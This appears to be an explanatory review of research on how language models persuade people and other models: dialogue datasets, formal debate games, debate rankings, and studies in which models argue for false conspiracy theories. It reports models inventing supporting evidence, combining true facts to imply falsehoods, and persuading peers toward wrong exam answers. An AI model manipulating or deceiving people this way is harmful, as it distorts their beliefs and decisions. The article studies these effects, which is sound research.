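# Persuasion by language model agents: why skill in logical reasoning does not carry over to persuasive dialogue, and how persuasion is measured

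## What a non-collaborative dialogue is, and why persuasion is one

In a persuasive dialogue, one party wants the other to believe or do something that the other does not yet accept. Rhetoricians have studied such dialogue since antiquity, and more recently computer scientists have built programs that attempt it. Most of these programs are now language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. This lets them hold a conversation on almost any subject.

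Suppose a language model is trying to persuade a woman to donate part of her two-dollar payment for an online task to a children's charity. The model asks whether she knows the charity. She does, but she thinks such organisations spend too much on staff. The model cites the share of the charity's income that reaches children. She says that's nice to hear, but her rent is due on Friday. The model then stops discussing overheads and asks for ten cents. She says she'll think about it, and enters a donation of five cents on the next screen, which the model cannot see.

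The model is the *persuader* and the woman is the *persuadee*. Her objections are *resistance*, and they differ in kind. A fact might answer her doubt about salaries, but no fact about the charity would help her pay her rent. The *outcome* is five cents, not her polite "I'll think about it" or the quality of the model's argument about overheads.

Does a language model that reasons well also persuade well, and if not, what else does it need? Here, "reasons well" means scoring highly on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, coding and multiple-choice problems. Models do badly on controlled tests in which success depends on working out what a particular other party knows and wants. Yet *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that they out-persuade human experts in text conversations with real people. Both results can be true, because a person may change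 her mind for reasons that don't require the persuader to understand her.

That holds for human persuaders too. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) tested people as persuaders. (Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict someone's behaviour from what they believe and want, and planning theory of mind is using that ability to choose what to ask and say.) When the targets were human, what these persuaders said would almost never have persuaded a perfectly rational target, but it persuaded the actual targets considerably more often. The persuaders seem to have worked out what the target believed and wanted when the task forced them to, and otherwise to have used other methods.

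### The models and the measure

A language model produces text in reply to text. It becomes an *agent* when someone gives it a goal and lets it choose a series of actions towards that goal. In persuasion, these actions are mostly messages. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) contrasts these visible steps with the implicit reasoning of conventional models.

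Recruiting people for thousands of test conversations is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a *simulated persuadee*, a second language model instructed to play the person being persuaded. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives this model a profile with personality traits and a speaking style, and hides the profile from the persuader.

Experiments with real people usually report a change in points. A participant marks her agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talks with the model, and marks it again. If she goes from 40 to 50, she has moved ten points, which papers often write as ten percentage points. The same change is a 25 per cent rise from her starting score, which sounds larger. Because some of that movement might have happened anyway, a control group marks the same scale without the persuasive conversation, and the *persuasive effect* is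 the difference between the groups. If the first group moves ten points on average and the control group moves two, the effect is eight. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 42,000 British participants in which the average was about ten points. That average could mean that everybody shifted a little, or that one person in five shifted by fifty points while the rest didn't move.

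### Conflicting goals

A *non-collaborative dialogue* is a conversation in which the parties' goals conflict at least in part. Li, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Trainable Non-Collaborative Dialog System*, contrast such conversations with tasks like reserving a restaurant table. A booking system is built to get the caller the table she wants, so the only difficulty is communicating the date, time and number of guests. The caller gives these details willingly because they help her get the table.

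Li and colleagues observe that when people in a conversation don't share a goal, they use small talk and off-topic remarks to build trust. In one of their examples, a system asks someone for a donation, and the person suddenly asks how it feels about war. Repeating the request would keep the system on task but probably lose the donor. A better reply says something about war and then leads back to the children who suffer from it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Strength Lies in Differences!* that resistance also depends on the persuader's behaviour, so a persuader can create some of the opposition it meets.

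A system trained to do what the user asks does not readily do any of this. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues*, found that the ChatGPT of early 2023 tended to compromise with its opponent when bargaining. That model is now several generations old, so the result illustrates the problem but may not hold for current systems.

Papers differ somewhat on what counts as non-collaborative. *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2023) adds the condition that the parties want to reach an agreement despite their competing goals. That condition seems too strong, because the survey's own examples include deceiving an attacker, and someone who strings a scammer along isn't hoping for an agreement with him. *Towards a Neural Era in Dialogue Management for Collaboration* (2023) counts even an agent that bargains with a human as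 collaborative, on the view that the two are working something out together. That's right in a sense, since hagglers do cooperate in having a conversation at all, but it blurs the most important difference here, whether the other party has a reason to resist.

Negotiation is the type of dialogue most similar to persuasion. In a negotiation, both sides can change their terms, as when a seller lowers the price and a buyer raises an offer. A persuader normally has no terms to concede, and only the persuadee's position is supposed to change. In *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, a review of formal models, Prakken follows the philosopher Douglas Walton in saying that negotiation settles a conflict of interest by a deal, while persuasion settles a difference of opinion. One can turn into the other midway. For example, a buyer and seller who start to argue about whether a ten-year-old television is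 obsolete have switched, for the moment, from negotiation to persuasion.

### Three hard cases

A therapist and a willing patient both want the patient to feel better, and the patient hopes the therapist succeeds. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) note in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that people often seek out persuasion of this sort, for instance in weight management and educational coaching. But the patient may still refuse a particular step that would bring relief, such as going to the party, and the two want different things on that point. So it makes sense to apply the definition to the point at issue rather than to the whole relationship. On that reading, most therapy contains some non-collaborative dialogue, and Han and colleagues use psychological consultation as one of their three persuasion scenarios.

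Persuasion is usually non-collaborative, but not by definition. A patient who believes she is worthless and wants to be talked out of it still needs persuading, even though her goal doesn't conflict with the therapist's.

A doctor who urges a vaccine on a hesitant patient wants the patient to stay healthy, as does the patient, so in Prakken's terms they have a difference of opinion and no conflict of interest. Their dialogue is still non-collaborative, because the doctor wants the injection to happen today and the patient, for now, wants to leave without it. The example is also practical, since the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) covers studies in which models wrote appeals for vaccination against COVID-19 and HPV.

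A debate before an audience is non-collaborative because the two debaters have opposed goals. Neither expects to convert the other, and the persuadees are the people listening. Prakken's framework allows for neutral third parties and for disputes that a third party decides, as when a court convicts a suspect who maintains his innocence. A debater has much less chance to learn about the persuadees than the model in the charity example does, because the audience is mostly silent. Winning debates may well take different skills from changing the mind of the person one is talking to.

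### Persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues call persuasion rational when it works by relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulative when it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage the other person's decision-making. They use "persuasion" for both, whereas Simon uses it only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The two kinds are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good medical evidence while also shaming the client. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate because patients agree more readily to the first. Both figures are true, and philosophers disagree about whether the surgeon manipulates anyone. The wider usage is more convenient for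 discussing experiments, since a ten-point shift in attitude is scored the same however the persuader produced it.

### How persuading someone differs from solving a mathematics problem

People often cite a model's scores on mathematics problems as evidence that it reasons well. These problems differ from a persuasive dialogue in at least five ways.

| | Mathematics problem | Persuasive dialogue |
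|---|---|---|
| Information | The problem statement contains it | Much of it is in the other person's head |
| Checking the answer | An answer key or a proof checker settles it | No key exists; someone has to measure belief or action afterwards |
| Who decides success | Anyone able to run the check | The persuadee |
| Effect of each move | The problem stays as it was | Each message changes what the persuadee thinks and will put up with |
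| One method for all cases | Often, within a type of problem | Rarely |

Hidden information is probably the difference that researchers have isolated most cleanly. In MindGames, the task in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), the persuader must get a target to choose a certain proposal by disclosing some information and withholding the rest. In the harder version, the persuader doesn't know what the target already believes or values. It has to realise that the target may see things differently and work out which facts about the target it is missing. Because the target volunteers nothing, the persuader then has to ask for those facts, a step with no equivalent in a mathematics problem, and decide when it has asked enough before choosing what to reveal.

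A persuader also can't take back a move. Someone solving an equation can cross out a bad approach and start again with the same equation, but a persuader who opens by making the persuadee feel guilty has to continue with someone who now feels guilty or annoyed.

These are differences of degree. The MindGames target is a simple program that always picks the proposal its values and information favour, so the task has right answers, which makes it usable as a test. The table gives reasons to expect that skill in logical reasoning will not carry over well to persuasion, but experiments are needed to find out whether that is true.

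### Two datasets

Much of the work on non-collaborative dialogue relies on two collections of conversations between people. Researchers hired the participants for both on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the older dataset, CraigslistBargain, which was built from real advertisements on the classified-ads site Craigslist. In earlier datasets, people divided up hats, books and balls, and mostly exchanged bare offers. In CraigslistBargain, one participant played the seller of a car, a phone or a sofa, and another played the buyer. Both saw the listing price, but only the buyer saw a target price, which the researchers set at 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the listing price. The dataset contains 6,682 dialogues.

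In one of them the item is a ten-year-old television listed at $275, and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer offers $150. The seller counters with $245 and free delivery, the buyer says $225 with delivery, and they have a deal. He and colleagues score a deal by its distance from the midpoint *m* between the listing price and the target *t*. At a final price *p*, the buyer's score is

(*m* − *p*) / (*m* − *t*)

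and the seller's score is the same number with the sign reversed. The midpoint here is $233.50, so a price of $225 gives the buyer 8.5 / 41.5, or about 0.2, and the seller about −0.2. Whatever one side gains the other loses. The formula is convenient, but it ignores the delivery, which the seller threw in and the buyer presumably valued.

In PersuasionForGood (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019), a human takes the model's place in the charity example from the start of this section. The researchers paired workers at random and asked one person in each pair to persuade the other to donate part of the task payment to Save the Children. Persuaders got tips on strategy, while persuadees knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. Everyone first filled in questionnaires on personality, moral views, values and decision-making style, because the researchers wanted to find out what persuades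 different kinds of people. After at least ten turns each, both people privately entered the amount they would give.

Of the 1,017 conversations, 545 (54%) ended with a donation from the persuadee. This percentage doesn't measure a persuasive effect in the sense above, because no comparison group received a bare request for money. In the 300 conversations that the researchers annotated in detail, 236 persuadees agreed to donate, but 88 of them then gave nothing and another 22 gave less than they had promised. Without the private box, anyone scoring these conversations from the transcripts would have counted many failures as successes.

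Wang and colleagues also labelled each sentence from the persuaders in those 300 conversations with one of ten strategies, if it used any. Seven are appeals, including logical appeal, emotional appeal and the "foot in the door", which starts with a small request and follows it with a larger one. The other three are kinds of question. Emotional appeals made no significant difference on average but raised the chance of a donation among more extroverted persuadees, as one would expect if no single method works for everyone (the sample was small, and the researchers warn against relying on this result). Practical information about how to donate, rather than logical or emotional appeal, was the strategy associated with more donations overall. Clear instructions may make giving easier or, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, people who had already decided to give may have been the ones who asked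 how.

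## Whether the sounder argument is the more persuasive one

An argument is *sound* when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Outside mathematics a conclusion rarely follows with certainty, so it is enough that good evidence makes the conclusion likely. An argument has *perceived persuasiveness* when readers say it is convincing, and a *persuasive effect* when it changes someone's view or action. Neither soundness nor perceived persuasiveness guarantees a persuasive effect. For example, the best argument for giving to a charity may be its audited accounts, but readers who compare several appeals may find a story about one child more convincing, and a plain note on how to donate may raise the most money. A logician or fact-checker can assess soundness without consulting readers, and readers' ratings are enough to measure perceived persuasiveness.

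Researchers often use ratings of persuasiveness as an easy substitute for measuring opinion change. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), people who already shared a chatbot's opinion rated it as more persuasive, but these ratings differed substantially from how much opinions changed. A chatbot that agrees with someone will probably sound convincing to them, but it has little room to change their opinion. Similarly, the better-rated of two health campaign messages is not reliably the more effective one.

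### A game with rules for losing

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define "winning an argument" precisely by treating the argument as a game. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews many such games and lists the moves most of them share. Each player has a public record of *commitments*, the positions they have taken so far, and most moves change this record.

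| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's record |
|---|---|---|
| claim *p* | Asserts *p* | Adds *p* |
| why *p* | Asks for reasons to believe *p* | None |
| concede *p* | Admits *p* | Adds *p* |
| retract *p* | Withdraws *p* | Removes *p* |
| *p* since *q* | Gives *q* as a reason for *p* | Adds *q*, and in some versions *p* |
| question *p* | Asks for the other side's opinion on *p* | None |

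The rules also limit the replies. For instance, a player who is asked "why" must give reasons or retract the claim. In the simplest kind of game, which Prakken calls pure persuasion, the player who made the original claim loses by retracting it, and the opponent loses by conceding it.

Suppose the model and the woman from the charity example play this game over the claim that the charity spends its money well (*p*). The model makes the claim and the woman asks why. The model answers that 85 per cent of the charity's income reaches children (*q*). She concedes the 85 per cent, but argues that the charity doesn't spend its money well, since nobody has ever checked whether its programmes help (*r*). The model withdraws its claim and loses.

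| Step | Player | Move | Model's record | Woman's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | claim *p* | *p* | empty |
| 2 | Woman | why *p* | *p* | empty |
| 3 | Model | *p* since *q* | *p*, *q* | empty |
| 4 | Woman | concede *q* | *p*, *q* | *q* |
| 5 | Woman | not-*p* since *r* | *p*, *q* | *q*, *r*, not-*p* |
| 6 | Model | retract *p* | *q* | *q*, *r*, not-*p* |

The game ended without establishing how well the charity spends its money. The woman may be wrong about *r*. Even if she is right, the model could have pointed out that unevaluated programmes might still help children. It lost because it gave up, and a more stubborn player with the same arguments would still be playing.

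Commitments aren't beliefs, either, since a player can defend a position in public without believing it. The woman might win the argument and still donate, or lose it and keep her money. In some of the other games that Prakken reviews, the outcome depends at least partly on what the two records together imply. Those games come closer to testing soundness, although they too largely take the players' premises as given.

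### Twenty-two debaters, ranked twice

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a debating platform called PERSUASIO on Prakken's rules to compare winning under those rules with being persuasive to readers. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates and three language models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium) in three versions each. In the base version, the model wrote its replies directly. In the multi-agent version, separate calls to the model drafted several candidate sentences for each permitted kind of move and then picked the most persuasive ones. The last version added relevant examples retrieved from a database of political arguments.

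All the debates were about the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, with one side arguing from the left and the other from the right. Of the 192 debates, 144 were between models, 36 were between a student and a model, and 12 were between students. The students didn't know whether their opponent was a person. A debate ended when one side conceded the other's opening claim or retracted its own. If neither happened within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a student took part, the platform recorded a draw.

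Separately, 3,234 crowdworkers read pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive speaker. They made 9,702 judgements, or 42 for each of the 231 possible pairs of debaters.

To turn both sets of results into rankings, Robinson and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for competitors who meet in pairs. It assigns each debater *i* a strength θᵢ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

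P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Two debaters of equal strength each have a probability of one half of winning. If Anna beats Ben three times out of four, her odds against him are three to one, so her strength exceeds his by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If Ben is ahead of Carl by the same amount, Anna's odds against Carl are nine to one, even if the two have never met. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the results, counting a draw as half a win for each side. Because the method assumes that one number captures a debater's strength against everybody, it can't represent a circle in which Anna usually beats Ben, Ben usually beats Carl and Carl usually beats Anna.

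All nine model configurations took the top nine places in the readers' ranking. Under the formal rules a student came first, and the readers' favourite fell to 13th. These are some of the largest moves:

| Debater | Place among readers | Place under the formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, multi-agent with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, multi-agent with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium, base version | 8 | 2 |
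| Student 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the polish that makes models' arguments appealing is not a reliable sign of logical soundness. They also note that the extra components tended to improve results with readers but had inconsistent effects under the formal rules, as the first two rows of the table suggest.

The two rankings differ less overall than they do at the extremes. Under the formal rules, the models' average place was 8th and the students' was about 14th, and students filled the bottom eight places. The models did better than the typical student on both measures, but their lead was much smaller on one. The two rankings put 38 per cent of all pairs in opposite orders, compared with about half for two unrelated rankings.

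The mismatch is not limited to models. Among the 13 students alone, the two rankings are almost unrelated (the rank correlation is about 0.04, where 1 would mean identical orders). The student readers liked best ranked 20th overall under the formal rules.

The study also covers only one topic, and its models are now several generations old. Robinson and colleagues call the work exploratory and ran no significance tests, so some of the differences may be chance. The students' places in the formal ranking are especially uncertain, because the 13 students filled only 60 seats in the debates, fewer than five each on average. Some students also said they weren't familiar with the distinction between left-wing and right-wing positions, which probably made it harder for them to argue for either. Mistral Medium never debated a student, so its second place is based entirely on debates with other models.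 The readers' ranking seems more reliable. Individual readers often disagreed, but the overall order was nearly the same among men and women and among people on the left and in the centre.

### Better arguments or more stubborn debaters?

The biggest problem is that the formal ranking measures who gives up. Each model judged for itself whether it had made a losing move, with no independent judge, on the assumption that a good debater recognises defeat. For the students, GPT-4o classified each sentence as one of the six moves and checked whether it amounted to giving up. In a test on 60 sentences, it scored only about 0.6 for classifying moves, where 1 is perfect. Much of the error came from confusing "why" with "question", neither of which can end a debate, but the score was still only about 0.75 without those two moves.

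Differences in willingness to concede could, in principle, produce the entire formal ranking. Suppose two debaters have equally good arguments, but one has a 2 per cent chance of conceding on each turn and the other a 6 per cent chance. The first will win about three-quarters of the debates that end in a decision. The Bradley–Terry formula then puts the first debater ahead by about 1.1, just as it would if that debater had won as often by arguing better.

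They probably didn't produce all of it, because debaters are presumably more likely to give up when they face a good argument. But the experiment can't separate the two influences. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be too deferential and others too reluctant to admit defeat. Their prompts described conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves, which should have made every model more stubborn, though not necessarily by the same amount. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) also cites independent evidence of such differences from earlier work, in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. Draws add to the uncertainty, because a debater who has no good reply but keeps talking until time runs out still gets half a win, and Robinson and colleagues don't report how many debates ended that way.

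A neutral judge scoring the same transcripts would help a lot, as Robinson and colleagues suggest. Until someone does that, there is much stronger evidence that models please readers than that they argue badly.

An experiment without concession rules points the same way. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, entered the model Llama 3.1 405B in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters, and five people rated each debate. The model won 51.2 per cent and came sixth out of 21 on average score. Raters generally gave it higher marks than the humans for presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about equal marks on most aspects of substance, including evidence and originality. So its advantage was in presentation, but the raters didn't find its substance any weaker than that of people who debate regularly. (These marks for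 substance are still impressions, since the raters weren't checking each inference.)

These debates suggest that models do better with an audience than under rules meant to capture logic. A model's success with an audience therefore seems to be weak evidence of how well it reasons, and a high score in mathematics may be equally weak evidence of how well it persuades.

### Swaying a debate and answering questions about it

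de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, looked for the same gap by a different route. They collected 51 debates and then asked language models questions about them. In 10 of the debates a person argued with ChatGPT, and in 28 a person argued with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to follow a formal dialogue game related to the ones that Prakken reviews. The remaining 13 were between models. The human participants chose their own topics, preferably ones on which they had strong opinions.

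With the formal game, 11 per cent of participants said afterwards that they had changed their minds, compared with 3 per cent for plain ChatGPT. (It's unclear what these are percentages of, since 3 per cent can't be a share of ten debates.) Participants made concessions in 10 of the 28 debates against GPT-4 Turbo, about 36 per cent. The gap between 36 and 11 per cent suggests that people conceded points without changing their overall view. Counting concessions, as PERSUASIO does for the opening claims, may therefore overstate persuasion.

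Listeners changed position more than participants did. De Wynter and Yuan converted the debates to audio, with similar male voices for both sides so that a model's neat prose would give it less of an advantage, and played them to three groups of five people. Listeners who didn't know that an AI was involved reported a changed position 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 per cent in the two groups that knew. There were only 15 listeners and no control group, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Some listeners who changed position may also have moved towards the human side.

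In the other half of the study, five professional annotators read the transcripts and answered questions about each argument, such as whether the speaker gave reasons for the thesis, whether those reasons were relevant and made the conclusion more likely, and whether the speaker dealt with the counterarguments. Four models, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 MoE and DeepSeek R1, then answered the same questions. The annotators agreed closely with one another, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, and no model averaged more than about 0.3. For example, all four models often answered that a speaker had given no reasons where the annotators found some.

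The models' scores also matched their choice of winner less often than people's did. When a person gave one debater's arguments more points in total, they also chose that debater as the winner 73 per cent of the time. For the models the average was 55 per cent, and for the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, it was below 40 per cent.

De Wynter and Yuan's data don't fully support their conclusion that models can argue persuasively without understanding the dialogue, because the models that failed the questions were not the models that had debated. GPT-4 Turbo might have answered better than DeepSeek R1 did. The questions also test whether a model applies a scoring guide the way the annotators do, and a skilled human debater could be poor at that. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) found models about as good as people at telling strong arguments from weak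 ones, although on a different set of debates. The data do support a more modest conclusion, that a model's skill in persuading an audience doesn't guarantee that models can analyse the same exchange reliably. This matters for benchmarks in which a model scores persuasive dialogues.

### Arguing for the false side

Researchers can test whether truth helps a persuader more directly with conspiracy theories, most of which are false, than with debates on healthcare or immigration, which have no agreed right answer. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans in total. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then had a short text conversation with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and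 rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all safeguards removed. On average, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The difference in size between the two changes was small enough to be chance. The ordinary GPT-4o gave almost the same result in the second experiment, with a fall of 12.9 points and a rise of 11.9. In both experiments, participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it. The experiments had no control group, but earlier experiments of this type found practically no change in belief among people who talked to a model about something unrelated.

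Arguing for the truth produced large changes in belief more often, an advantage that the averages do not show. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a conspiracy theory mostly moved people slightly, towards thinking that it might be true.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether the content of a model's arguments matters much, or whether people respond to fluency or a friendly tone. Its two experiments, with 2,193 people who already believed a conspiracy theory, removed possible causes of the model's success one at a time. Only an instruction to persuade without facts or arguments substantially weakened the model. It remained about as effective when participants knew its goal was to change their minds, when its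 replies were half as long, and when it sent a single tailored message instead of holding a conversation.

So people do respond to reasons, or at least to what look like reasons. They usually can't check whether a claim is true during a conversation, so an invented fact can persuade them as a real one can. In the first two experiments on arguing both sides, the instructions explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. When the ordinary GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy, 23 per cent of its supporting claims were false.

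In the third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of arguing against a conspiracy hardly changed, at 11.0 points, but the effect of arguing for one dropped to 4.6 points. Part of the drop came from the model not really trying in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory. In these it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. But even when the model did try, the effect was 64 per cent of its previous size. This seems to be the clearest sign in any of these studies that soundness can help a persuader, since someone who may use only true claims has more of them available when arguing for the true side.

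Even so, a persuader can argue fairly effectively for a false conclusion with true claims. Under the accuracy instruction, only 6 per cent of the model's claims in support of conspiracies were false, yet belief in the conspiracies still rose. The model could select suggestive facts, omit context, and combine true statements to imply something untrue. Checking claims one by one is therefore not enough to establish that an argument is sound, because each premise may pass a fact-check even when the argument as a whole is bad.

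The fourth experiment compared newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and raised belief in the conspiracies by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After they heard the case against their theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After they heard the case in favour from one of the three compliant models, that share rose by less than nine points, which could be due to chance, even though their private belief had clearly risen.

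## Whether better reasoning makes a model a better persuader

*Transfer* is improvement on one kind of task that brings improvement on another. People who say that skill in reasoning doesn't transfer to persuasion may have any of three claims in mind:

- The comparison claim is that models with higher reasoning scores don't persuade more than models with lower scores.
- The switch claim is that a model doesn't persuade more when it reasons before replying than when it replies directly.
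- The text claim is that the logic of a message is not what persuades.

Each claim could be true without the others. If reasoning makes every model a little more persuasive, but the models that are best at mathematics happen to write in a dry style that puts people off, then the comparison claim is true and the switch claim is false. If persuadees weigh the logic of what they read, but every model already writes logically enough to satisfy them, then the text claim is false, even though better reasoning would not make a model more persuasive.

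In the PERSUASIO debates, the readers' favourites did poorly under formal rules, which is some evidence for the claim about text. The debates don't show how turning on a model's reasoning affects its persuasiveness.

### The argument for expecting no transfer

There is a fairly simple argument for the comparison and switch claims. Reasoning tests reward a model for deriving a checkable answer from the information in the question. Persuasion depends on another party's state of mind, which the persuader can't see and which changes during the conversation. Training for the tests gives a model no signal about that state of mind, so it shouldn't make the model more persuasive. (The text claim needs separate support, because it concerns how persuadees react and not how models learn.)

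Mathematics fits this description of reasoning tests. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A proof checker can confirm such a result, and the problem involved no information hidden in another person's mind. But a task can have both a checkable result and hidden information. When two companies negotiate a contract, anyone can compute each side's profit afterwards, although neither side knew the other's limit during the talks. A developer can train a reasoning model on such tasks, so the premise describes the usual reasoning tests, not reasoning in general.

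A persuader may not have to know the persuadee's hidden state of mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, models did worse than chance at persuading a simple program when they had to discover its knowledge and preferences, yet they outperformed human persuaders in every condition when the targets were people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests a possible reason: a persuader who makes many claims is more likely to include one that appeals to the persuadee. This weakens the argument, but it doesn't show that reasoning helps, since a model may be able to produce plenty of relevant claims without reasoning first.

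Learning mathematics can change how a model does other things, so the premise about training is too strong. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems alone, using two methods. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked solutions, in this case from a larger model. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four tests of other skills, including answering questions in a conversation and following instructions, from 45.7 to 53.2. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it to below 30.

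None of those four tests involves changing anyone's mind, and some of the gain may have come from a raw model learning to give orderly answers. Still, the results from Huan and colleagues make it hard to claim that training on mathematics gives no signal about anything else. The weaker premise, that it gives little signal about persuasion, is plausible, but measuring how little requires experiments.

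### Models persuading other models

*Reasoning or Rambling?* has evidence on all three claims. The researchers had seven language models, three of which can reply with or without reasoning, try to persuade one another. In the main test, the persuadee first answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a large exam that covers many academic subjects. If that answer was correct, the persuader sent a single message arguing for a particular wrong answer, which it had been told to treat as true. The persuader succeeded if the persuadee then switched to that wrong answer.

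One question asks which animals most pandemic influenza viruses come from. A persuader argued that the answer was "humans" because a virus has to adapt to people before it can cause a pandemic, and the persuadee agreed.

The researchers ranked the models by their mathematics scores. Lower-ranked models gave up correct answers more often, but a model's rank made little difference to how well it persuaded others. The same was true for 1,000 debatable claims with no right answer. This supports the comparison claim and fits earlier work they cite on the diminishing returns from larger models. However, the study covered only seven models, which differ in much more than their mathematics scores.

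To test the switch claim, the researchers let a persuader reason privately before it wrote its message. On the MMLU questions, the success rate fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, and rose by 1.7 points for Hunyuan-7B. So private reasoning did not consistently help, as the switch claim predicts.

The task may explain part of this result. The researchers suspect that reasoning introduced conflicting material into the messages, and a model that reasons carefully about a wrong answer has more chances to detect the error. Something similar happened to the model that had to promote conspiracy theories truthfully. Private reasoning might help more when the persuader is defending a true conclusion, because this problem wouldn't arise.

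Reasoning did make the persuadees give in less often, by 3.4 points on average when they saw only the persuader's message and by 10.4 points when they also saw its reasoning. That makes sense, because a persuadee in this test has to check an answer to an exam question, which is what reasoning models are trained to do.

The results changed when the persuadee could read the persuader's reasoning as well as the message. Success on the MMLU questions then rose by about 21 points on average. To find out why, the researchers took one pair of models, with Hunyuan-7B as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B as the persuadee, and replaced the reasoning with other material. (A *token* is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write.)

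| What the persuadee saw in addition to the message | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

These figures all bear on the text claim, because the persuader and its message stayed the same throughout. Random tokens, which contain no logic, produced 15.3 points of the 19.5-point rise from 46.3% to 65.8%. Even 20 random tokens raised success to 54.7%, and 1,000 raised it to 66.2%. The rise is therefore weaker evidence that a persuadee who can follow the reasoning finds it convincing, which would count against the claim.

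Repeating the conclusion, which gives no reasons either, did better than the real reasoning, but the repetition itself seems to have added almost nothing. In a follow-up at the same average length, stating the conclusion once among meaningless padding succeeded about 73% of the time, and stating it ten times did no better.

The 32.4% result suggests the opposite. Replacement reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Flash made the persuader less successful than adding nothing. If persuadees ignored what the extra text meant, Gemini's reasoning should have worked about as well as random tokens. The researchers attribute the drop to flawed or conflicting reasoning. Gemini may also have written out its doubts about the answer it was supposed to defend, in which case the persuadee was right to take notice. So the text claim seems true only in the sense that a message can persuade without good logic, since the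 content of the reasoning does seem to make a difference.

The researchers also found that one persuadee model gave far more weight to a message's conclusion than to its explanation. When they hid the conclusion but left the explanation, a persuadee that had given in before no longer gave in. This evidence is limited, because hiding the conclusion can also hide which answer the persuader wants.

No people took part in any of these tests. The replacement experiment used a single pair of small models, and the persuadee had to reply with one letter. A person who received several hundred random tokens would probably think the sender was malfunctioning. The *Just the Facts* experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that people respond to content more than to length. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that persuasive effect was more closely linked to the number of checkable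 claims than to the number of words, though the link was about equally strong for accurate and inaccurate claims.

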